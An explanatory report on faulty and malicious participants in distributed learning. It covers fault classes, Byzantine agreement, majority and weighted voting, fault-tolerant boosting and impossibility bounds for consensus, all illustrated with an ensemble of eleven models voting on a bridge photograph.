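# Faulty and malicious participants in distributed learning: why wrong answers are counted and silence is not

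## In what ways can a participant fail?

Distributed learning spreads one learning task over several computers, or several trained models, and combines their results. For example, eleven models, each on its own machine, might vote on whether a photograph shows a crack in a bridge. The correct answer is "yes", and eight of the models send it to all their peers. One sends "no" to all of them, one never replies, and one sends "yes" to some peers and "no" to others. The correct answer still has a clear majority, but these three models have failed in different ways, and a remedy for one failure may not help with the other two.

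Each machine or model in such a group is a node. A node gets information about the others only through messages, and most protocols (the rules for exchanging them) run in rounds. In each round, every node sends its messages, waits for a set time called the timeout, reads what has arrived and moves on to the next round. *Consensus learning* (Magureanu and Usher, 2024) defines an ensemble as a collection of machine-learning models whose predictions combine into a single output, and calls each model a base learner. In the simplest ensemble, each base learner's prediction is its vote and the majority wins. The paper proposes adding a second phase, in which the base learners exchange their predictions and revise them before the output is final.

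The consensus problem is how to get nodes that exchange messages to settle on one answer. Magureanu and Usher list four conditions for solving it: every honest node eventually decides, no node decides twice, no two honest nodes decide differently, and if all nodes propose the same value, that value is the decision. A node is honest if it follows the procedure truthfully, even if its model is wrong most of the time. The first condition, called liveness, and the third, called safety, matter most here. Either is easy to achieve alone, since nodes can satisfy safety by never deciding, or liveness by each sticking with their own first guess. It is harder to achieve both when some nodes misbehave.

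### Three questions about a reply

Nodes can judge another node only by its messages. A reply may fail to arrive in time, have the wrong content, or differ between recipients. A clock helps nodes detect late or missing replies, and they can compare what they received to find differences. Wrong content is harder to detect, because nodes that already knew the right answer would not need to vote.

A timeout can reliably detect a fault only on a synchronous network, where there is a known upper limit on how long a message takes. An asynchronous network has no such limit. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that a timeout requires a fixed maximum time for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that agree to within a fixed margin. Suppose a node should start on a message at time T, the message needs at most μ to produce and deliver, and any two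 working clocks differ by at most τ. The receiver can then stop waiting when its own clock shows T + μ + τ. If the message arrives after that, the sender or the line was faulty. On an asynchronous network, the receiver cannot tell a slow node from a dead one, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one node may crash. Magureanu and Usher therefore assume a synchronous network for their communication phase.

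The usual fault classes differ in how they answer the three questions.

| Fault | Does a reply arrive in time? | Is the content right? | Does everyone receive the same content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Yes, until the node stops for good | Yes, as long as replies come | Yes, except perhaps for a message under way when the node stopped |
| Omission | Some replies never arrive | Yes, when a reply arrives | Some nodes may receive it and others nothing |
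| Timing | Too early or too late | Yes | Some may receive it in time and others late |
| Consistent wrong value | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equivocation | Yes | Wrong for at least some receivers | No |
| Byzantine | Anything | Anything | Anything |

Several of these classes are nested. *The Customizable Fault/Error Model for Dependable Distributed Systems*, by Walter and Suri, reproduces a diagram of them that engineers call the onion. At its core is the fail-stop fault, in which a component halts and all the working components can detect that it has. The next layer is the crash, in which a component halts but the working components may not all detect it. A crash is a special case of omission in which every message from some moment on is missing, and an omission is a timing fault with an infinite delay. The outermost layer is the arbitrary or Byzantine fault, which covers any deviation, including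 messages that are late, missing, false, or different for different receivers. A node that falls silent therefore also has a Byzantine fault, though a very mild one.

Because the classes of fault are nested, a protocol that tolerates a broader class also tolerates the narrower classes within it, up to the same number of faults. In *Atomic broadcast*, Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1995) derived a family of protocols for keeping identical data on every working processor. They started with omission faults, then added timing faults, and then the Byzantine faults that message authentication can expose.

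Machine learning mostly uses the blunter distinction between crash and Byzantine failures. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, describe a crashed node as one that works as intended until it stops interacting with the system, whereas Byzantine nodes may inject false data and collude. They also separate two layouts, though they acknowledge that there is no agreement on the names. In what they call a distributed setup, nodes report to one central server and usually cannot communicate with each other. In a decentralised setup, there is no server and the nodes have to reach a common result among themselves. If all eleven models report to one server, the two-faced model has only one receiver, so whatever it sends counts as one ordinary vote. Equivocation becomes a danger when several receivers each keep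 their own tally.

### The Byzantine generals

The word "Byzantine" comes from the story Lamport and his co-authors used to present the problem. Several divisions of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors who want to prevent agreement. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while traitors may do anything. Lamport later explained that he used a story because Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle about dining philosophers had received more attention than he thought it deserved, and he concluded that presenting a problem as a story gets it noticed.

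The paper reduces the problem to one commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Suppose there are two lieutenants. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. In the second case, the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. In both cases, Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He can't tell the cases apart, so he must attack in both, because the first case requires it. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat. So when the commander is the traitor,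 the two loyal lieutenants obey different orders, which violates safety. Lamport and colleagues show that with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

A traitorous commander may also send nothing. The lieutenants must still obey some order, so the paper has them retreat by default, though this means treating an order that nobody gave as if it had arrived.

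### Hybrid fault models

Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, point out that a classical Byzantine design, which assumes the worst of every fault, needs four channels to withstand a single fault and gains nothing from a fifth or sixth, even though five or six suitably organised channels could withstand more faults of the simpler kinds. Hybrid fault models try to make use of the extra channels by allowing for several classes of fault at once. Lincoln and Rushby build on a scheme by Thambidurai and Park that has three classes: benign, symmetric and asymmetric.

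An example from Walter and Suri shows how benign, asymmetric and symmetric faults differ. The correct value is 50, and receivers accept anything from 0 to 100. If a node sends nothing, or sends 130, each receiver can detect the fault alone. This is a benign fault, as is a late message or one that fails its checksum. If the node sends 30 to one receiver and 70 to another, both values are plausible, and the receivers can detect the fault only by comparing them. This is an asymmetric fault. If the node sends 30 to both, the fault is symmetric, and the receivers learn from comparing values only that they hold the same number. They would need the value from another source to suspect a fault. A node that sends a good value to some receivers and an obviously invalid one to the rest is a borderline case, but it counts as asymmetric because the receivers end up with different views of the node.

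"Benign" thus describes how easily others detect the fault, not how much harm it does or how the node came to fail. The class also depends on the receivers' checks, and Walter and Suri stress that a designer can turn a severe fault into a benign one by adding an error-detecting code. A range check helps little with a yes-or-no label, because both answers are legal. Of the eleven models, the silent one is benign in this scheme and the two-faced one is asymmetric. The model that sends "no" to everybody may not be faulty, but if it is, the fault looks symmetric.

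Leaving silent nodes out of a count can cause errors, at least when nodes relay reports of silence to each other. Thambidurai and Park's algorithm Z discards benign faults that receivers can recognise. A node that receives a missing or obviously bad value records an error mark, passes that mark on to the others, and leaves all error marks out of its majority vote. Lincoln and Rushby found that this can fail with five processors. Suppose the sender is silent and one of the four receivers is an equivocator. The three good receivers all record an error and tell each other so, while the equivocator sends each of them a different made-up value. Each good receiver then holds three error marks and one value, discards the marks, and adopts the equivocator's value. The three end up with three different answers, and adding more processors does not help. Algorithm Z had come with a proof of correctness.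 Lincoln and Rushby then wrote a faulty version of their own, "proved" it correct as well, and reached a sound algorithm only by having a computer check the proof.

### Cause and behaviour

Thambidurai and Park called their symmetric and asymmetric faults "malicious", and Walter and Suri kept the word. Lincoln and Rushby dropped it because they found the anthropomorphism unhelpful, and renamed the classes manifest, symmetric and arbitrary. The change was justified, because the same kind of fault can occur with or without intent. Lamport and colleagues describe a broken input unit that puts a marginal voltage on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. This is equivocation, just like the treacherous commander's, but nobody intended it. Even a sound clock can produce the same effect if two processors read it just as it advances. Conversely, a saboteur who cuts a cable causes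 only silence. In Lamport and colleagues' algorithms for unsigned messages, the failure of the line between two processors is indistinguishable from the failure of one of the processors. Magureanu and Usher also remark that Byzantine behaviour in a learning network may simply result from faulty communication.

"Malicious" has a second, more useful sense, which is the worst case. The designer assumes that the bad nodes know everything, act together and choose the most damaging message each time, because a protocol that survives this will also survive accidents. The presumed cause of a fault does matter when designing signatures. Lamport and colleagues sketch a simple scheme in which a processor signs a message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A processor that malfunctions at random will produce the right signature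 for a given message about once in P attempts, so a large enough P makes the risk negligible. The scheme is weak against a person trying to forge signatures, because anyone who obtains a suitable message and its signature can calculate the secret number. Lamport and colleagues treat that case as a problem for cryptography.

The word "faulty" has different meanings in two literatures. In consensus theory, any node that deviates from the protocol is faulty, whether it crashes, delays or deceives. Magureanu and Usher use "faulty" only for a participant that gives a first answer and then takes no part in the communication phase, and they call a participant that does not follow the process truthfully "malicious" or "Byzantine". An honest model that gives a wrong label is neither. In the machines that Lamport and colleagues had in mind, several processors run the same computation on the same input.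 All the sound ones must produce the same output, so a processor in the minority is suspect. Base learners in an ensemble, by contrast, have different training data and often different designs, so some disagreement among them is normal.

### Two ways to stall

Stalling means keeping the group from deciding. A participant can do this in two different ways, one of which is to stay silent. If the rule is to wait for all eleven votes, a single model that never replies holds up the other ten forever. Lamport and colleagues therefore assume that nodes can detect a missing message, so that a traitor cannot block a decision by sending nothing.

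The other way to fail is to reply promptly but keep the group divided. Suppose that five of eleven models favour "yes" and five "no", and the eleventh sends "yes" to the first five and "no" to the rest. In a single round of voting, each of the ten counts six to five for its own side and the group splits, which is a failure of safety. If the models keep polling each other until they agree, similar behaviour can prevent them from ever agreeing, which is a failure of liveness. In Slush, the protocol that Magureanu and Usher use, each node repeatedly asks a small random sample of nodes for their current answers and adopts an answer that enough of them give. An attacker who could see the whole network might reply to every poll with whichever answer was behind at that moment, so that neither side ever won. Magureanu and Usher acknowledge that attackers with such knowledge can stall Slush indefinitely,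 and they limit their analysis to malicious nodes that send the wrong label every time. A timeout doesn't help against a node that keeps the group divided, because all its replies arrive on time.

The claim in this report's title comes from Magureanu and Usher's comparison of the communication phase with a central vote. They argue that communication reveals when a node has dropped out, so the group can continue without it. In a simple majority vote, they argue, the same node's first answer should still count, even if it is wrong, because the vote cannot reveal a broken connection. Their argument concerns what a group can observe, and a wrong answer may well do more damage than a missing one. This leaves open whether a group should count an answer it cannot show to be faulty while excluding a node it can see is silent.

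## What does a wrong vote cost a majority, and what does a missing vote cost?

Suppose the eleven models send their answers to one trusted server, which counts the votes and announces the majority. The server gets at most one answer from each model, so a model gains nothing by equivocating, and its vote can only be right, wrong or missing. A wrong vote does more damage than a missing one, usually at least twice as much. The ratio depends on how accurate the models are, how the server treats missing votes and what information it has about each model.

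### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. An odd number of voters, n, choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P(p,n)=\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

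Each term is the probability that exactly j voters are right, and the sum covers every j that makes a majority. As Magureanu and Usher state the theorem, the majority is more accurate than a single voter with at least three voters and p below 1, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. They credit Hansen and Salamon with bringing the theorem into machine learning by treating each base learner as a biased coin that lands on the right label with a given probability. For eleven models, each with an accuracy of 0.7, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 0.922.

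Independence is the harder assumption to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because common causes such as shared evidence affect many voters. Models also share common causes when they learn from overlapping data or receive the same blurred photograph. Suppose each of the eleven models is right on 80% of clear photographs and 30% of blurred ones, and a fifth of the photographs are blurred. Each model's overall accuracy is still 0.7, but the majority's is only 0.806. Adding more models hardly helps, because a large group gets nearly all the clear photographs right and nearly all the blurred ones wrong.

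Considering clear and blurred photographs separately could restore independence, but the models do worse than a coin toss on the blurred ones. That violates Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but finds the claim that larger groups are more reliable easier to defend. Condorcet's assumptions are still useful for comparing a wrong vote with a missing one, as long as nobody treats the resulting accuracies as forecasts.

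### The margin

The majority is right when the margin, the number of right votes minus the number of wrong ones, is above zero. Losing a right vote lowers the margin by one, but changing a right vote to a wrong one lowers it by two, because the right answer loses a vote and the wrong answer gains one.

Suppose that w of the n models vote wrongly, s are silent and the rest vote correctly. The margin of right votes over wrong ones is (n − w − s) − w = n − 2w − s, so the majority is right exactly when n > 2w + s. A group of eleven can therefore tolerate ten silent models or five wrong ones. If three are wrong, it can also tolerate four silent ones, because the four right votes still win. A fifth silence would produce a tie.

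The same two-to-one ratio appears in error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can recover it if some symbols go missing or change on the way. In the most efficient codes, each extra symbol makes up for one missing symbol or half a wrong one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Lagrange Coded Computing*, extended this rule to distributed computation. In their scheme, a master wants to apply a polynomial function f to K pieces of data. It fits a polynomial curve through the pieces and sends each of N workers a different point on that curve. Each worker applies f to its point and returns the result. The results lie on a second curve, and once the master has enough correct points to reconstruct it, it can read off all K answers. If S workers are silent, A are wrong and the data need not be kept secret from the workers, the scheme succeeds when

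$$N \ge (K-1)\deg f + S + 2A + 1$$

For a single piece of data, the first term is zero and the condition becomes N > 2A + S, the same as for a majority vote. For four pieces and a quadratic function, the master needs seven workers even if none fails. With eleven workers, it can tolerate four silent workers, two wrong ones, or one wrong and two silent. *List-Decodable Coded Computing* (2021) states that tolerating one Byzantine worker takes as many extra workers as tolerating two stragglers, which are workers that reply too late or not at all.

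Ensembles can't easily use such codes. Cassuto and Kim (2021) point out in *Boosting for Straggling and Flipping Classifiers* that someone would have to reliably encode the outputs of several classifiers together, which is not feasible in common distributed settings. In addition, an honest worker in a coded computation returns the correct value, whereas an honest model in an ensemble may be wrong 30% of the time.

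### Eleven voters, two failures

When honest models make mistakes, a missing vote reduces the expected margin by less than one, because the vote might have been wrong anyway. A model with accuracy p adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to the margin on average. At an accuracy of 0.7, this is 0.4, so the margin falls by 0.4 if the model is silent. If the model always votes wrongly, it subtracts 1 instead of adding 0.4, so the margin falls by 1.4, three and a half times as much. This ratio is exactly two only for models with perfect accuracy, and it grows without limit as accuracy falls toward 0.5.

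A faulty line that reverses a model's votes does less harm than a model that is always wrong, because it also corrects the model's mistakes. It turns an accuracy of 0.7 into 0.3 and reduces the correct answer's lead by 0.8 votes on average, exactly twice as much as silence does.

The binomial formula turns these margins into probabilities. In the table, two of the eleven models fail and the other nine each still have an accuracy of 0.7.

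| What the two failing models do | Group is right | Group is wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual (all eleven are honest) | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Stay silent, majority of votes cast wins | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Stay silent, six matching votes still required | 0.730 | 0.025 | 0.245 |
| Send votes that a faulty line reverses | 0.824 | 0.176 | 0 |
| Always vote wrongly | 0.730 | 0.270 | 0 |

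If the majority of votes cast wins, two silent models lower the group's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and two that are always wrong lower it by about 19. The group is right if at least five of the nine honest models are right when the other two are silent, but it needs six when the other two vote wrong.

If one of eleven models is silent, the remaining ten votes may tie. The server can then toss a coin. *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference* (Shicht and Cassuto, 2025) uses the same rule. With it, ten equally accurate models do exactly as well as nine, because the tenth vote can change the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie, and it does this equally often to right and wrong leads. The first silence among eleven models therefore lowers the majority's accuracy by 2 points, and the second doesn't lower it further.

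Silent models reduce accuracy more when some of the remaining models are malicious. With no malicious models, four silent models reduce the majority's accuracy from 0.922 to 0.874. If two others always vote wrongly, four silent models reduce it from 0.730 to 0.528, because at least four of the five remaining honest models must then be right.

### The choice of denominator

The 0.901 and the 0.730 for two silent models come from the same nine votes. The first figure applies when the server requires a majority of the votes cast, and the second when it requires a majority of all eleven models. Under the second rule, a missing vote hurts the right answer as much as a wrong vote does, since neither helps it reach six. But a missing vote doesn't help the wrong answer either, so when the right answer falls short, the group usually makes no decision. If the two models always voted wrongly instead,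 the group would choose the wrong answer whenever the right one fell short.

Requiring six votes out of nine, one more than a bare majority, cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 9.9% to 2.5%, but the group fails to decide about a quarter of the time. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a delay would do. The delays may be acceptable if an engineer can look at the undecided photographs.

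Many systems have no such third option and fall back on a default. If the server reports "no crack" unless six models vote "yes", each silent model has the same effect as a "no" vote. When the bridge has a crack, the group misses it 27% of the time, as it would if the two silent models always voted "no". When the bridge is sound, the silence lowers the chance of a false alarm from 7.8% with all eleven models voting to 2.5%.

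If a server counts only the votes cast and ten of eleven models are silent, the eleventh decides alone, with an accuracy of 0.7. The server can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of votes, but then silence can again prevent a decision. Where nodes have no trusted counter and must wait for each other, silence is even the worse failure under some bounds.

### Unanimity

If all votes must agree, one wrong vote blocks the right decision, however large the majority for it. Eleven independent models with an accuracy of 0.7 are all correct only 2% of the time, and they almost never all agree on the wrong answer, so they nearly always fail to decide. If one of them always votes wrongly, the chance of a right decision falls from 2% to zero. The effect of a silent model again depends on the denominator. If the server requires eleven votes, one silent model also blocks the decision. If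 only the votes cast have to agree, one silent model slightly raises the chance of a right decision, to 2.8%, because only ten models have to be correct.

Unanimity makes sense when a false "yes" is much worse than no decision. Belucci, Lounici and colleagues (2026), in *VertCoHiRF*, use it for clustering, which sorts data points into groups without labels. Their agents have different information about the same data points, as hospitals might have different measurements of the same patients. Each agent groups the points separately, and two points go into a shared group only if every agent has put them together. The paper proves that Byzantine agents cannot force two points together if at least one honest agent separates them, even if the Byzantine agents collude. They can only block or delay legitimate merges.

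In one experiment, two agents sorted 1,200 points. One could distinguish only two groups, which lay on concentric spheres, and the other only three, which lay at corners of a square. Combining their groupings recovered all six true groups perfectly. A majority vote would work poorly here, since neither agent was wrong to separate points that the other had put together.

The rule's weakness is that a single agent can prevent all merges by giving every point its own label. The procedure stops when the set of points still under consideration no longer shrinks, so that agent could end it before any groups had formed.

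### Weighted votes and known liars

Counting all votes equally is best only if the voters are equally accurate. According to Magureanu and Usher, Nitzan and Paroush proved that the best rule that always gives a decision is a weighted majority in which each voter's weight depends only on its accuracy. If a voter is right with probability p, its weight is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

A "yes" from a model with accuracy p is p / (1 − p) times as likely when "yes" is the right answer as when "no" is. If the models are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up and can serve as the weights of the votes. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the server adds the weights of the "yes" votes, subtracts those of the "no" votes and chooses "yes" if the total is positive. With natural logarithms, a model with an accuracy of 0.7 has a weight of 0.85 and one with 0.9 has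 2.20, so the better model can outvote two of the weaker ones but not three.

A model that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right less often has a negative weight, so the server should count its vote in reverse. A model that is always wrong has a weight of minus infinity, because reversing its vote always gives the right answer. Two such models would therefore raise the group's accuracy from 0.922 to 1 if the server could identify them.

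The server should ignore a model's silence if the model is equally likely to be silent whether or not the bridge has a crack, because that silence has a weight of zero. But suppose a model crashes on 20% of photographs that show a crack and on 5% of the others. Its silence is then four times as likely when there is a crack, so it has a weight of 1.39 in favour of "yes", more than the vote of a working model with an accuracy of 0.7.

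If the server knows exactly how a malicious model behaves, that model can do no more harm than a silent one, because the server can ignore its vote and may do better by reversing it. A wrong vote does more harm than a missing one only because the server does not know which votes to distrust.

A server can sometimes identify a faulty classifier by comparing answers over a batch of inputs. Shicht and Cassuto study ensembles in which one classifier's outputs arrive flipped with some fixed probability. Their simplest detector counts how often each classifier disagrees with the majority of the others and selects the one that disagrees most. They tested it on four neural networks that distinguished even from odd handwritten digits, in batches of 100, 200 or 300 images, and excluded the selected network from the vote. Without detection, accuracy fell linearly as flips became more frequent. With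 detection, once flips were frequent enough, accuracy came close to that of an ideal server that always removed the faulty network.

Removing a faulty classifier replaces its wrong votes with missing ones, which do less harm to the majority. If nearly all of its outputs are flipped, reversing its votes would be better still. A server would need the flipping probability to do this, and another of Shicht and Cassuto's detectors also estimates it. The simplest detector always flags a classifier, so if none is faulty, the server removes a sound one.

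### Training an ensemble to expect failures

A missing vote of weight α lowers the weighted margin by α, and a flipped one lowers it by 2α. The ratio is still two, but the classifiers with the largest weights now do the most damage when they fail. Kim, Cassuto and Varshney (2019) examined this problem for AdaBoost in *Boosting Classifiers with Noisy Inference*. AdaBoost trains weak classifiers one after another, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. A classifier's weight depends on the log-odds of its accuracy on the training examples, with the difficult ones counted more heavily.

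Kim and colleagues assumed that the classifiers send their votes by radio and that noise flips some of them. More transmission power makes a flip less likely, but the total power is limited, so they gave more of it to the classifiers with larger weights. To reach an error rate of 10% on a breast cancer dataset, an equal split needed about 2.2 times as much power as their best allocation with ten classifiers (3.5 decibels more), and about 2.6 times as much with twenty (4.2 decibels more). An attacker could use the same calculation to choose which classifiers to jam.

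Cassuto and Kim instead changed the training to prepare the ensemble for failures. Ordinary AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−m) over all training examples, where m is the weighted margin on an example. A right vote of weight α multiplies an example's loss by exp(−α), a wrong vote multiplies it by exp(α), and a missing vote leaves it unchanged.

Their first training objective is the expected loss when each classifier fails independently with a known probability. If a classifier is silent with probability η, the factor for a right vote becomes

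$$(1-\eta)\,e^{-\alpha}+\eta$$

If its vote flips with probability ε, the factor becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-\alpha}+\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha}$$

The risk that a classifier's vote goes missing changes which training examples later classifiers concentrate on, but not the formula for the classifier's weight, because a vote that does arrive is as trustworthy as before. The risk that a vote flips lowers the weight. In Cassuto and Kim's formula, which uses half the log-odds, a classifier with a training error of 30% has a weight of 0.42 if its vote never flips. If its vote flips 10% of the time, its effective error rises to 34% and its weight falls to 0.33.

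The server can also adjust for missing votes after training, because it can detect which ones are missing. Cassuto and Kim therefore calculated and stored separate weights for different sets of classifiers that might reply, and the server uses the weights that match the votes it receives. They offer no equivalent method for flipped votes, because the server cannot detect which votes have flipped.

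They tested these methods on synthetic data with eight very simple classifiers, each making a single yes-or-no split of the data. For missing votes, they averaged the results over 25,000 random draws of which classifiers failed. Training that allowed for missing votes gave higher accuracy than ordinary AdaBoost, and adapting the weights to the votes received improved it further. Training that allowed for flipped votes also helped. Bagging, which trains the classifiers separately and gives them equal votes, was less sensitive to missing votes but generally less accurate. The test was favourable because the data were artificial and the classifiers failed independently, whereas one broken link on a real network may silence several at once.

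For their second objective, Cassuto and Kim consider the worst single flip instead of random failures. They calculate the ensemble's exponential loss with each classifier's votes reversed in turn, and call the largest result the "1-flip loss". To reduce it, they cap the classifiers' weights. A high cap lets a single flip do too much damage, and a low one gives the best classifiers too little weight, so they search for the cap with the lowest 1-flip loss on the training data.

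Cassuto and Kim tested this method on a face-detection dataset with ensembles of 8 to 16 classifiers. In each run, they reversed all the votes of a different classifier, and they averaged the three lowest accuracies for each ensemble. The cap helped at some ensemble sizes and hurt slightly at others, but the gains were much larger than the losses. The experiment covered only flips, though they say the method extends easily to silent classifiers. The method can also cover several flips at once, but training then takes longer because it has to find the worst case among all pairs or triples of classifiers.

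## Why can a group not wait for a silent node?

Without a trusted server, each of the eleven models has to send its answer to the ten others and keep its own tally. Suppose one model holds ten answers, including its own, split five to five, and the eleventh has not arrived. If the eleventh model has crashed, the model waiting for it will never decide, which violates liveness. If the eleventh model is only slow, giving up on it may split the group, which violates safety. Under a rule that a tie means "no", the model that gives up decides "no", while a neighbour that received the vote in time counts six to five for "yes".

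The server did not have this problem because it kept the only tally. It could stop counting at any moment, and the result it announced was the group's answer.

### Dead or merely slow

On an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol (one without coin tosses) can remove both risks if even one node may crash without warning. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in 1985 in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. The result holds even if the network eventually delivers every message correctly and exactly once, no node lies, the nodes choose between only two values, and only one node ever has to decide. It assumes that the nodes cannot use timeouts or detect a crash in any other way.

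The proof works with configurations, which are complete snapshots of the group, including the internal state of every node and all the messages still under way. Because the protocol is deterministic, what happens next depends only on which node acts next and which message, if any, it receives. A configuration is open ("bivalent" in the paper) if the group could still decide either way, and settled ("univalent") if only one decision remains possible. The proof assumes that some protocol always reaches a decision despite one crash, then derives a contradiction by showing that an unlucky order of messages can keep the group in open configurations forever.

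The proof first shows that some starting configuration is open, meaning that it can still lead to either answer. For eleven models, twelve starting configurations can be lined up from all "no" to all "yes", with one model's answer changing at each step. The all-"no" end must lead to "no" and the all-"yes" end to "yes". If all twelve were settled, a configuration settled on "no" would be next to one settled on "yes", and the two would differ in only one model's answer. If that model is silent from the start, the other ten have the same information in both configurations. They must tolerate one crash, so they still decide, and they make the same decision in both. That decision contradicts the answer that one of the two configurations was supposed to be settled on, so at least one of the twelve must be open.

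Next, the proof shows that the group can receive any message and still be open, if the message arrives at the right moment. Take an open configuration and a message e addressed to model p. Suppose that delivering e always settled the result, however many other steps came first. Then there would be two configurations, one step apart, where delivering e settles the result on "no" in the earlier one and on "yes" in the later one (or the reverse, which doesn't affect the argument). Call the step between them e′.

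If e′ takes place at a model other than p, the order of the two steps makes no difference. The group could then settle the result on "no" by taking e, and reach a configuration settled on "yes" by taking e′ next, which is impossible. If e′ also takes place at p, suppose p pauses before either step. The other models have to allow for a crash, so they decide without p. But p can still wake up and take e, which leads to "no", or take e′ and then e, which leads to "yes". The others would have made a final decision while both results were still possible, which is also impossible.

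This step can be repeated forever. The nodes take turns receiving their oldest waiting message, each time after whatever delay keeps the configuration open. No node crashes and every message arrives, but the group never decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow such a run, because the protocol must be able to carry on without any one of its nodes.

A version of this problem arises in databases when several machines must all record a transaction or all discard it. Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous protocols then in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", during which a delay in one process could make the whole procedure wait indefinitely, and their theorem implies that every such protocol has one.

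The theorem shows that no deterministic protocol can rule out getting stuck, not that groups often do. It also depends on nodes being able to crash while the protocol is running. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision when some nodes are dead from the start, as long as a majority are alive and none dies later. With eleven models, each living model sends a message to the others and waits to hear from five of them. It then sends out its answer with the names of those five, and waits for the same information from every model it has heard from or seen named in a list. This waiting is safe because a model that has sent one message is alive and will send the next. From the lists, all the living models can work out the same core group of at least six, and they decide using only that group's answers, whether the other models are dead or were just late.

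### How many replies to wait for

When nodes may crash at any time, designers usually fix in advance the number of silent nodes, f, that a group of n nodes must tolerate. A node that waited for more than n − f replies, counting its own, could wait forever, so it has to proceed once it has n − f. Bracha and Toueg, in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* (1985), build their protocols from rounds that follow this rule.

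Two nodes may proceed with replies from different sets of nodes. Each set has n − f members, and the whole group has only n, so the sets share at least

$$(n-f)+(n-f)-n=n-2f$$

nodes. This overlap is what stops two parts of the group from going separate ways. If nodes can only crash, a shared node told both sides the same thing, so one is enough. That requires n − 2f to be at least 1, or n > 2f. If faults may be Byzantine, up to f of the shared nodes may have told the two sides different things. The overlap must then contain more than f nodes to be sure of including an honest one, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

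When f nodes have not replied, the group must still allow for f faulty nodes among those that did, because it cannot assume that the silent nodes are the faulty ones. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) explains that the f silent nodes may be honest but slow, in which case f of the nodes that replied may be faulty.

| Nodes (n) | Faults allowed for (f) | Replies to wait for | Nodes shared by any two sets, at least | Honest nodes among them if faults are Byzantine, at least | Enough for |
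|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Crash faults only |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Crash and Byzantine faults |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | Crash and Byzantine faults |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Crash faults only |

If a trusted server collects the answers and the other models are always right, a group of eleven could survive ten silent models or five wrong ones. Without the server, and with no limit on delays, it can survive five crashes or three Byzantine faults. Finer bounds, covered later, count silent and equivocating nodes separately. The group cannot measure f, the number of faults to allow for, so it has to assume a value. If eleven models wait for eight replies and four models crash, the remaining seven never proceed.

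No protocol can exceed the bound for crashes. If five of ten models may crash, each half of the group must be able to decide alone, because the other half may have crashed. Suppose one half favours "yes" and the other "no", and every message between them is delayed until both have decided. The two halves will then reach different decisions, although no model has crashed. The proof by Bracha and Toueg also covers protocols that make random choices.

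They also showed that the bound is sufficient by giving a protocol that meets it. Suppose up to two of the eleven models may crash. In each round, every model sends out its current answer and the number of votes it counted for that answer in the previous round, then waits for nine messages. A message with a count of at least six votes is a "witness" for its answer. Witnesses for opposite answers cannot occur in the same round, because any two sets of six models out of eleven share at least one model, and that model sent the same answer to everybody. A model that receives a witness adopts its answer, and a model that receives none adopts the majority answer among its nine messages.

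A model decides when it receives three witnesses in one round. Every other model misses at most two messages in that round, so it receives at least one of the three witnesses and adopts the same answer. If at least seven of the eleven models start with the same answer, the protocol reaches that answer within three rounds.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because Bracha and Toueg assume that message delays are partly random. In any round, each message has some minimum chance of being among those its receiver counts. Eventually, nine working models will receive only each other's messages for three rounds in a row, and then they all decide. A run could still go on forever, but the probability of that is zero.

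### Three nodes and four

The Byzantine bound is easier to see in small groups. Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, one of which may be faulty, and each has to proceed after two replies, including its own. A's answer is "yes" and B's is "no". C is Byzantine and sends "yes" to A and "no" to B. Because the messages between A and B are slow, A has two votes for "yes" and B has two for "no" before those messages arrive. If two matching votes are enough to decide, A and B reach different decisions.

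Each honest model has counted the liar's vote but not the other honest model's. A cannot avoid this, because it would have had the same two votes if B had crashed and C were honest, and it would then have waited forever for a third.

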